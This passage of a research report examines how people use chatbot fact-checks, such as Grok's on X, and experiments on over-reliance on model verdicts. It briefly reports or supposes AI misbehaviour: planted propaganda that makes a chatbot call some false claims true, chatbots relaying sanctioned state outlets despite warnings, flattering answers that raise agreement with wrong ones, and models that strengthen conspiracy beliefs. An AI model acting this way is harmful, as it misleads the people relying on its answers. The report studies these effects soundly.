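Both results could be right if planting works on only a few claims. Suppose it makes the invented chatbot always answer "true" on 2 percent of false claims and has no effect on the rest. The chatbot's accuracy on false claims falls only from 80 percent to 78.4 percent, a change that most audits are too small to detect. But whenever a reader asks about one of the affected claims and gives the answer its usual ratio of 1/4, the reader becomes more confident in a falsehood.

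A more recent test shows a simpler route for propaganda. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. A chatbot may therefore still use a source after retrieving a page that warns about it. Because the prompts named the outlets, the test doesn't show how often their material appears in answers to neutral questions.

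## How people use chatbot verdicts in public arguments

People arguing over the size of the crowd on Boston Common shared Grok's answer as a screenshot. Few of the chatbot's answers spread that widely. Researchers have now collected large samples of the requests, which show who asks, what they ask about and, less clearly, why.

### Who asks, and about what

The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, a paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. According to Wack and Warren, its newest version, from September 2026, covers 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. In the first version, which had a slightly higher total, such requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, noted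 in its article on the paper that "Is this true?" was the most common message of any kind to Grok, with 447,083 posts in about six months.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans than about posts by Democrats, and both chatbots were more likely to rate the Republican posts inaccurate. Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers or crowds of raters found the same difference in accuracy. Republicans may write more of the widely read political posts on X, which could explain the extra requests.

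Other teams found that fact-checking made up a larger share of requests to Grok. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges in all languages from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and used a language model to assign each request one purpose. It classed 17.8 percent as attempts to verify something, 36.6 percent as requests for information and 12.5 percent as debate. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, studied 41,735 English exchanges from August to November 2025 and allowed each to have several purposes. They put fact-checking at 21.7 percent, though the model they used to sort the exchanges sometimes misclassified debates with Grok as fact-checks. The shares differ partly because the researchers defined fact-checking differently.

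Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8 percent of users asked Grok only once, and that 1.46 percent asked five times or more. The first figure probably overstates how many people tried it once and stopped. The researchers used a random sample of exchanges, so someone who asked ten times could appear in it once. The sample also covers the feature's first weeks, when many people were trying it out. Those who appeared once asked for verification more often than repeat users (20.2 percent against 15 percent), while repeat users were more inclined to debate.

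Most answers reach few people besides the person who asked. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes. In the autumn sample, half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started those conversations had a median of 39,304 views. Mei and colleagues note that users tend to call Grok hours after the original post, often deep in a thread, and tend to have fewer followers than the person who started it. About 38 percent of posts that mentioned Grok got no reply.

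People who see a reply from Grok respond to it less than they do to human replies in the same thread. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads and compared Grok's posts with those people wrote in the same conversation, excluding the opening post. Grok's posts drew 37.5 percent fewer replies and 8.3 percent fewer likes.

A chatbot's error can reach more people than any one reply does. Hundreds of people may each get their own answer under a popular post, as happened with the fake airport video from the war between Israel and Iran. View counts for Grok's replies also leave out anyone who saw a screenshot elsewhere.

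### The posts people question are often true

Wack and Warren used the requests to find out what people doubt. They took a 10 percent random sample of replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample had 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day across the platform. They left out requests about posts that had since disappeared. They also left out requests about posts that were themselves replies, because volunteers rarely write Community Notes on those. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts, and they recovered Grok's answer to 30,390 of the requests.

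A small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each answer true, false, mixed or declined. To check its labels, two people labelled 100 of the answers, and each chose the same label as the model 74 percent of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether an answer was clear or mixed. When a person and the model both chose true or false, they agreed at least 95 percent of the time.

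Of the posts Grok answered, it called 40.0 percent true and 37.9 percent false. Excluding mixed and declined answers leaves 19,042 posts, of which Grok called 51.4 percent true. This share varied little by subject, from 49.4 percent for religion and identity to 58.3 percent for science and climate. The share is 46.9 percent when counted by request instead of by post, because posts that Grok judged false drew more requests.

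If Grok were biased toward "true", it could produce this even split from posts that were mostly false. For example, if it rated 90 percent of true posts and 30 percent of false posts as true, it would rate 51.4 percent of all posts as true when only about 36 percent were.

Wack and Warren's comparison of Grok with a Perplexity model offers some evidence on Grok's possible bias toward "true" verdicts. It covered 600 requests, 200 for each of Grok's "true", "false" and "mixed" verdicts, and the Perplexity model was not given Grok's answers. It disagreed with Grok's "false" verdicts slightly more often than with its "true" ones, whereas a bias toward "true" would produce the opposite pattern. If Perplexity's verdicts are treated as correct, the share of requests about true posts rises from 46.9 to 50.2 percent, with a margin of about four points either way. But the Perplexity model may share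 some of Grok's errors, and it was given only a note that a post included a picture or video, not the picture or video itself.

The even split is about what Americans expected. Wack and Warren had a survey company ask 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often Grok answers "true", and the median guess fell between 45 and 54 percent. Anyone who assumes that people mostly question falsehoods would expect a lower share.

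People can be misinformed by rejecting true posts as well as by believing false ones. A resident who dismisses the police bulletin's 3 percent rise in violent crime as a cover-up is as misinformed as one who believes the councillor's 40 percent. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons made people more sceptical of accurate reports as well as false ones. People who hear only about falsehoods may therefore become too sceptical.

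Professional fact-checkers give such doubters little help. "True" verdicts fell from 13 percent of their total in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, an American news organisation, is an exception at 73.7 percent. It answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, which suggests that the share is low elsewhere largely because of how editors choose claims.

Community Notes help them even less, because X does not display notes that mark a post as accurate. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. Raters found these notes helpful in 60.6 percent of ratings, compared with 50 percent for notes that marked a post as misleading. According to its guide, X plans to make these notes eligible for display.

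Notes that dispute a post are also scarce. By October 2026, 84.4 percent of the questioned posts had no note of any kind, and 3.3 percent had a displayed one. Notes were displayed on 7.0 percent of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6 percent of those it judged true. Grok had given about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note. For most of the questioned posts, Grok's verdict was the only one available.

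### Doubt, mockery and borrowed authority

People often type the same question, "@grok is this true?", for different reasons. They may want to know, may be making fun of the poster, or may already have an answer and want the chatbot to give it for them.

People often ask chatbots about a claim because they sincerely doubt it. Mei and colleagues saw people ask about a rumour that Donald Trump had died in office and whether pictures were AI-generated. Others asked Grok questions that fact-checking cannot settle. In one thread from Migliarini and colleagues' data, a user asked Grok which of three Nigerian politicians it would vote for based only on competence and credibility, and it chose Peter Obi.

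The share of requests counted as mockery depends on who judges the tone. A bare "is this true?" under an obvious joke may be a joke in return, or the person asking may have missed the joke. Wack and Warren had Claude read each request next to the post it answered, and it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5 percent of answers as humorous. Bobek and colleagues found humour in 9.9 percent of all requests to Grok, a total that includes requests unrelated to fact-checking. The uncertainty does not much affect Wack and Warren's main result. When they kept only the requests that Claude considered sincere, the share of posts judged true rose from 51.4 to 53.2 percent.

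In 18.9 percent of the exchanges in Mei and colleagues' data, a user sought support for an argument. Some users began with a phrase like "isn't it the case that", and some quoted an earlier Grok reply instead of asking again. One user had Grok explain the idiom "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Another repeatedly asked for ten more names of opponents of COVID-19 vaccines who had died of the disease, and used the lists in a public argument. Each answer in such a series might be accurate, but the user had chosen the conclusion in advance.

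The Quint, an Indian news site with a fact-checking desk, described a dispute over schooling in the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. A woman defended her post with a screenshot in which Grok endorsed it, with the words "no agenda, just numbers talking". Another user asked Perplexity, which also found the claim true. Somebody else then reworded the question and got a different response. A more detailed prompt produced the objection that directly comparing the two states using the survey in question might be misleading. The survey was the same throughout, but the person who wrote the question chose how much context the chatbot would consider.

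Mei and colleagues found that Grok rarely flattered users who were wrong, and often defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts". Users who had asked it to settle a dispute sometimes argued with it when it disagreed with them, or accused it of serving Elon Musk or the mainstream media.

Another reason to invoke a chatbot is to correct a stranger without starting a fight. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that invoked Grok, on five heated subjects including vaccines, election fraud and staged mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections (72 percent) had drawn personal attacks on the corrector, while none of those invoking Grok had.

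The difference is too large to be chance, though zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. Whether Grok caused it is much less clear. Caramancion counted users who merely asked Grok whether a claim was true as having made a correction, so the comparison is partly between questions and flat contradictions. A polite question might have escaped insults without any chatbot, and people who ask Grok may be milder in general. Some of the anger may also have been directed at Grok, as Mei and colleagues' examples suggest, and insults to the chatbot did not count as attacks on the person. The sample left out corrections that nobody answered, so 72 percent is not the typical corrector's risk. Caramancion acknowledges that the data do not show users' motives or establish a cause.

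A user who writes "Grok says this is false" may avoid insults, but does so by not vouching for the correction.

### Journalists who watch the questions

Reporters can use fact-checking requests to Grok to find claims worth investigating, even if they ignore its answers. In March 2026 Indicator launched a public tracker of the posts that draw the most English-language requests. For each day, it highlights the post that drew the most requests within 24 hours and shows the number of requests, a typical reply, and whether volunteers have proposed or attached a Community Note. Mantzarlis, who advises against trusting Grok on breaking news, argues that a high number of requests is a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok replied.

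Fact-checkers can use requests to Grok as early leads. Among the questioned posts in Wack and Warren's data that had a displayed note, only 5.7 percent displayed it before the first request to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. A fact-checker who watched the requests could often have started work before any correction was public.

Volunteers do not seem to have used this signal in 2025. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note, after accounting for replies, reposts and other differences between posts. They suggest that X could pass the requests on to note writers. X users can already ask for a note directly, but those requests go disproportionately to posts by very prominent accounts.

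Ranking posts by number of requests introduces biases. A post that millions see will collect more questions than an equally doubtful one that thousands see. The tracker covers only requests in English, the people who ask Grok lean Republican, and some of the requests are jokes. Wack and Warren also note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, which may change who asks during the events that reporters care about most. If about half of the questioned posts are true, a journalist who treats the list as a catalogue of falsehoods will often be wrong, though a widely doubted claim that turns out to be true may still deserve an article.

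### Rules on pasting a model's answer

Some online communities restrict how members may use chatbot text. English Wikipedia tightened its rules in March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors who overwhelmingly supported the change (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The old guideline barred editors only from having a model write a new article from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using models to generate or rewrite any article content, because such text often violates the site's core content policies.

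The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance, and to improve their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. An early version of the second exception allowed "refinements", but the text that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted on 27 March allows only "basic copyedits". Both versions warn that a model can change the meaning of a sentence until the cited sources no longer support it. Editors also need more than signs of style to justify sanctions, which protects people who happen to write like a chatbot.

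These rules govern the text of articles. For research, Wikipedia's page on responsibly using large language models says a chatbot can help an editor find sources, but the editor should then read them and write the passage without relying on the chatbot's summary. This advice, which is not binding, amounts to treating the chatbot's answer as a lead. Editors might also paste chatbot answers into discussions with each other to win a point. Wikipedia's information page on large language models says others may hide comments that a model has obviously generated.

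LessWrong's 2025 policy, which its moderators have since rewritten, was more permissive. Members could paste a chatbot's answer or a whole conversation if they labelled it and put it in a section that was collapsed by default. The rest of the post had to make sense without it, so members could show where an idea had come from but still had to make the argument in their own words.

In December 2025, a user called embedding-shape asked in *Ask HN*, on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, whether the site should forbid replies that amount to "I asked this chatbot, and here is what it said". The user complained that long generated texts made it harder to read what other people thought. Another member replied that the site's rules already forbade such replies.

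## Over-trust: what it is and what experiments find

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. Researchers can count both in an experiment by choosing claims whose truth they already know and recording whether each participant accepts the model's answer.

Over-trust is the attitude behind over-reliance, but one case of over-reliance doesn't prove over-trust. If a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will accept about one wrong answer in twenty, and her confidence may still be reasonable. She over-trusts the chatbot if she treats each answer as certain.

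Automation bias is an older and broader term, from research on automated aids such as those in aircraft cockpits. It means giving an aid's output more weight than other available evidence, which leads people to follow bad advice and miss problems the aid did not flag. As Trattner notes in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning with AI, people monitor an aid less once it has proved reliable and check its advice more after seeing it fail. People may therefore be least likely to catch a chatbot's mistakes when it rarely makes them.

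### What average accuracy hides

Suppose someone judges 70 out of 100 claims correctly, both with and without a chatbot. The average suggests that the chatbot made no difference, but it may have corrected 15 of her mistakes and led her to abandon 15 correct judgments. A simple formula separates the two effects. If the model is right with probability p,

net gain = p × G − (1 − p) × L

G is the improvement in a person's accuracy on claims the model gets right, L is the loss on claims it gets wrong, and p is the share of claims it gets right. The net gain is zero when p = L / (G + L). If p is higher than that, people are more accurate with the model on average.

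Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured both quantities with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They recruited 80 online workers, 16 for each of five groups, and asked each worker to judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs returned by a search, and a third saw GPT-3.5's verdict with a short explanation the model had written from those paragraphs. The other two groups tested ways to reduce over-reliance.

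The table gives the share of correct judgments in the first three groups.

| What participants saw | All claims | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

On average, the explanations worked as well as the paragraphs, and people took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance.

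Even people who never saw GPT-3.5's answers did worse on the claims it got wrong, so those claims were probably harder. The loss, L, is therefore the difference between scores on the same claims, 0.49 − 0.35 = 0.14, not the drop from 0.87 to 0.35. The improvement on the other claims, G, is 0.87 − 0.61 = 0.26, so the break-even value of p is 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35. GPT-3.5 was right on 78 percent of the claims, well above the break-even value. The formula gives a net gain of 0.78 × 0.26 − 0.22 × 0.14, or about 0.17, while the averages in the table give 0.15. Rounding and the random choice of claims for each participant probably account for the difference.

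The explanations compare much less favourably with reading the paragraphs. G falls to 0.08 and L is 0.19, so the break-even accuracy rises to 0.70 and the net gain at 78 percent accuracy is about 0.02. If GPT-3.5 had been right 60 percent of the time and people had reacted to it in the same way, its explanations would have been better than no help but worse than ten paragraphs of Wikipedia.

The break-even value also depends on how well the user judges claims alone. An expert might judge 80 percent of claims correctly without help, both where the model is right and where it is wrong, but follow the explanations as readily as the online workers did and end up with the same scores of 0.87 and 0.35. She would gain 0.07 when the model is right and lose 0.45 when it is wrong, so the explanations would help her overall only if the model were right at least 87 percent of the time. The formula also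 counts every mistake equally, though publishing a false accusation does more harm than doubting a true piece of trivia.

Trattner cites a more recent experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. The break-even value is 15 / 40, or 0.375, close to the 0.35 from Si and colleagues' comparison with unaided people.

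### Why people followed wrong explanations

Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment both over-relied and under-relied on GPT-3.5. They accepted 65 percent of its wrong verdicts and rejected 13 percent of its correct ones. In 100 typical claims, that makes about 14 errors from over-reliance and ten from under-reliance. Rejecting verdicts lowered their accuracy overall, because they rejected only about eight wrong verdicts along with those ten correct ones. Participants scored 74 percent using their own judgment, but would have scored 78 percent by copying every verdict.

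This shows that scepticism helps only when people can tell which answers to doubt. Copying the model's answers still isn't a good habit, because it works only if the model is more accurate than the person, and users rarely know whether that is true for the claim they are checking.

Si and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions. Many wrote that ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

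When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41 percent of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one true claim stated that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then gave a place of death and a cemetery that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues to the errors that remain.

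People who rejected a correct explanation mostly relied on their own knowledge or guessed. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they had once toured the prison and seemed to remember the room.

These figures are a poor guide to how often people over-rely on today's chatbots, because each group had only 16 people and the claims were written to mislead. The experiment is still useful for its method of scoring right and wrong answers separately.

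### Headlines that ChatGPT could not confirm

A study of political news had a less encouraging result. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024, first posted in 2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. Both sets of participants were divided into four groups: one saw only the headlines, one also saw fact-checks written by people, one saw a ChatGPT 3.5 assessment under every headline, and one could click to reveal that assessment.

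The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 70 percent of the true headlines and 30 percent of the false ones has a discernment of 40 points. If a warning lowers those shares to 50 and 10 percent, she has become more sceptical of all headlines but no better at telling true from false, and her discernment is still 40 points.

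Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Among people who saw ChatGPT's assessment under every headline, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the group without help, though this difference could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. Discernment in sharing did not improve either, and letting people choose whether to see the assessment made almost no difference to the averages.

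ChatGPT had identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It was much worse with the true ones. It confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about the remaining 13, often answering that something was possible but that it had no information.

When DeVerna and colleagues separated the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict, they found two significant changes in belief, both harmful. People were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and about 9 points more likely to believe false headlines it had labelled uncertain. They also became about 11 points more willing to share true headlines labelled true, but about 10 points more willing to share false headlines labelled uncertain.

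"Unsure" made a headline more believable, possibly because participants had seen ChatGPT call many other headlines false, so a headline without this verdict seemed to have passed a test. Wack and Warren cite an experiment with a similar result, in which warning labels on some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

Believing the headlines ChatGPT was unsure about would even have been a good strategy, because 13 of those 15 were true. A participant who believed every headline that ChatGPT did not call false would have been right about 16 of the 20 true headlines and 18 of the 20 false ones. But participants had no way of knowing that the "unsure" headlines were mostly true, and in a different set they could easily have been mostly false.

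These more detailed results rest on very few headlines, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The finding that wrong verdicts do harm comes from four headlines, and the effect of "unsure" verdicts on false headlines comes from two. Something else about those two headlines could have made participants respond unusually to any added text.

One group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people in this group who opened the assessment were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not. People may have clicked on headlines they already found plausible, and those who click often may differ from those who don't, so the difference doesn't show that reading "false" made them believe the headline. The same problem affects any comparison on X between users who ask Grok about a post and users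 who scroll past it.

### Newer chatbots that did change beliefs

The survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* reached a more favourable conclusion. Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that their beliefs became more accurate. The effect was similar in size to those earlier studies had found for professional fact-checks. However, those studies used different people and claims, while DeVerna and colleagues tested human and chatbot checks in the same experiment.

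When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, but this was not the case for Perplexity. The brand can therefore change how much weight readers give an answer even if the text stays the same.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested how much a chatbot's political leaning matters. They gave GPT-5.1 live web search and instructed it to adopt either a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlook. The left-leaning bot could search only outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning bot only outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, although both were told to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Each answer began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

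Each of the 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again. All 412 participants in the first study used two bots, while the 293 in the second chose one of the two.

In the first study, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 of a point on average and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by 0.96 and raised trust in false ones by 0.45. The second study gave similar results, though trust in false headlines that the bot called true rose less, by 0.27.

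For true headlines, a wrong "False" therefore did about as much harm as a correct "True" did good, so the break-even value of p is 0.96 / 1.89, or about one half. For false headlines it is 0.37. The bots were well above both values, labelling 80 to 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the bot, the study and whether the headlines were true.

The answer "unverifiable" had no consistent effect on trust in true headlines, which fell by 0.63 in the first study and rose by 0.19 in the second. Trust in false headlines fell in both studies, whereas in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment uncertain answers made false headlines more believable. How people interpret an inconclusive answer may depend on the explanation that comes with it, or on what they expected the chatbot to be able to find.

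The bots' politics mattered surprisingly little, although most participants noticed them. In He and colleagues' first study, people gained less trust in a correctly confirmed headline when both the headline and the bot seemed politically distant from them, as when a conservative asks an apparently left-wing bot about a true story that helps the Democrats. The study found no such pattern for false headlines. The pattern did not reappear in the second study, probably because few people used a bot they disagreed with. Given the choice, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

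This is compatible with the partisan response to Grok. The bots in He and colleagues' experiment had no public reputation, and participants had to infer each bot's politics from a list of outlets and the bot's answers. Grok has a famous owner and a history that many Americans have opinions about. People may react to the name before they read the answer, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

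He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from taking a second look, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. These effects can't be the whole explanation, because trust moved in opposite directions after right and wrong verdicts. The bots' accuracy is harder to generalise, because the false headlines all came from fact-checking sites and the bots had instructions to look for fact-checks, so they could often find a published verdict.

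### How both results can hold

ChatGPT 3.5 did not change how well people told true headlines from false ones, while newer chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate. The newer systems may have been right more often, but that alone does not explain the difference, because ChatGPT 3.5 correctly labelled 90 percent of the false headlines.

The fact-checks by human professionals in the same experiment help explain the difference. They also hardly changed belief in false headlines. Nearly all their benefit came from true ones, which people became about 16 points more likely to believe. ChatGPT did well on the false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, where people's beliefs had the most room to improve.

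A rough calculation shows how much a chatbot's accuracy matters, even when people react to its verdicts in the same way. Suppose people had reacted to ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts on the true headlines as they did to GPT-5.1's in He and colleagues' first study. ChatGPT 3.5 got 15 percent of these verdicts right and 20 percent wrong, so trust would have changed by 0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96, a fall of about 0.05 of a point before counting the "unsure" answers. GPT-5.1 got at least 80 percent right on true headlines. At 80 percent, with every other verdict counted as wrong, trust would have risen by 0.55 of a point.

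He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from those of DeVerna and colleagues. The earlier study used ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search and had not been set up for fact-checking; its headlines varied more in age; and its participants read a fixed answer, while those in the later study could converse with the chatbot. Search makes a chatbot right more often. Conversation may instead make each answer more persuasive, which would increase both the benefit of right answers and the harm from wrong ones.

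DeVerna and colleagues told participants that ChatGPT had written its assessments but did not say who had written the human fact-checks. Some of the 18-point advantage for human checks could therefore reflect distrust of ChatGPT, although its failure to confirm true headlines probably matters more.

That failure would matter on X as well, where Grok judged about half of the questioned posts to be true. A chatbot that caught every falsehood but could not confirm an accurate post would be little help to people who doubted one. It is less clear how Grok's users react, because Wack and Warren could see users' questions and Grok's answers but not whether users believed the answers. The experiments may not show this either, because participants judged headlines picked by researchers, while users on X pick the post and may already want a particular answer.

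### A friendly chatbot, and checking it with itself

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what participants would see or which chatbot they would question. At home, people can also check other websites. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants do this while answering six multiple-choice questions, and used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and the answer was wrong half the time by design.

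Half the participants saw neutral answers. The other half saw the same content with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start, and a friendly offer to discuss the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it, after accounting for differences between people and questions. The friendly version had no significant effect on how many answers participants got right. Both findings can be true because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

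Yazan and colleagues interpret the result as a form of over-reliance that users do not notice, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. When the chatbot was right, the friendly style increased agreement by almost as much, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is more likely that warmth makes people agree somewhat more in general, which would do harm when the chatbot is wrong and good when it is right, as in the formula.

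People who trusted chatbots more also did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out over all the questions. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was correct. This saved them from some errors but made them reject some correct answers, which is under-reliance.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of habit. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. Participants with high trust were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to send the experiment's chatbot another message. In effect, some of them checked its answer by asking it again, but agreement between two answers from the same chatbot is very weak evidence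 that they are correct.

People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Those who generally used other AI tools were more accurate, but participants who consulted more of these tools than usual on a particular question did no better on that question. The results therefore don't establish that a second chatbot is a better check than web pages. The tools may have helped, or people who use several of them may be better at this kind of task.

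The researchers also chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a web search readily turns up support for the wrong answer. For example, many websites name Estonia, in 2000, as the first country to recognise internet access as a basic human right, but the answer key gives France, in 2009. The sample is unusual too, since most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension. Because everyone saw a chatbot's answer, the study can't show whether people would have done better without one.

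### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

Conversations with a model can change strongly held beliefs. A 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, cited by He and colleagues, found that such conversations produced a lasting reduction in belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 study by Costello and others in which models were as effective at increasing such beliefs as at reducing them. A model therefore doesn't have to be right to persuade people, and people who believe a correct answer may still be no better at judging the next claim.

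The study closest to fact-checking is by Rani and colleagues. By Trattner's account, participants judged claims better while they could talk to an AI, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over a month. The study had no comparison group, so the decline could have had other causes, such as participants tiring of the task or the later claims being harder.

Experiments with comparison groups exist in other fields. Trattner cites one by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, then did worse in an exam without it than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. In another, by Wiles and colleagues, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. Neither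 experiment shows what happens to someone who asks Grok about a few posts a week.

Trattner's own theory is that people learn to judge claims mainly by attempting the check themselves. In one of his examples, the only evidence that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise is a trial in trained athletes, and an assistant correctly answers that this is insufficient. Someone who copies the answer gets the right verdict on one drink, but misses the practice of asking whether the trial studied the people the claim is about, which would also help them judge claims about a reading app or a medicine. Similarly, the useful habit with the councillor's crime figures is to ask which offences and which area a percentage covers.

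The theory implies that developers could leave people with less skill by making an assistant more accurate, if people check less when it seems reliable. This could happen even if people receive a correct explanation after every answer. Trattner has so far supported this with simulations, which show what follows from the assumptions but not whether real people behave that way. The theory also concerns structured practice with expert feedback, which a reply on X does not provide.

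There is better evidence that people can retain such rules. Trattner reports that the effects of corrections, accuracy reminders and media-literacy training faded within weeks or months in the studies that measured how long they lasted. But rules for judging claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or through a podcast, still helped people a year later.

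## What gets people to check an answer

Someone who knows how to check a claim may still decide it isn't worth the effort. That effort depends partly on what comes with the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't.

In one of their examples, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. A person can only trust it or solve the maze herself. If the program also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding the path.

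Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. In their five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots.

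In the case of the councillor's post, a chatbot could quote the row of the police bulletin that the 40 percent figure came from and give the page number. A reader could confirm that in a minute, though finding the bulletin without help might take an hour. Another chatbot could write that the figure is consistent with police data, fits a wider trend and has appeared in several news reports. These claims make the answer more believable, but to check any of them the reader would still have to find the police data, which was the original job.

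An exact passage can confirm what the bulletin contains, but no passage can confirm that "no official source supports this claim", just as a faulty path through a maze doesn't prove that there is no way through.

Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 experimental tasks in which an AI advised people. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 tasks showed a clear benefit of this kind from explanations. Such a neat split is suspicious because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known.

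### Passages against explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. An AI had extracted answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. The 162 American participants marked 15 answers correct or incorrect, and the researchers had made about 30 percent of them wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

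| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If a share w of the answers is wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accept is (acceptance − accuracy + w) / (2w). Here, w is 0.3.

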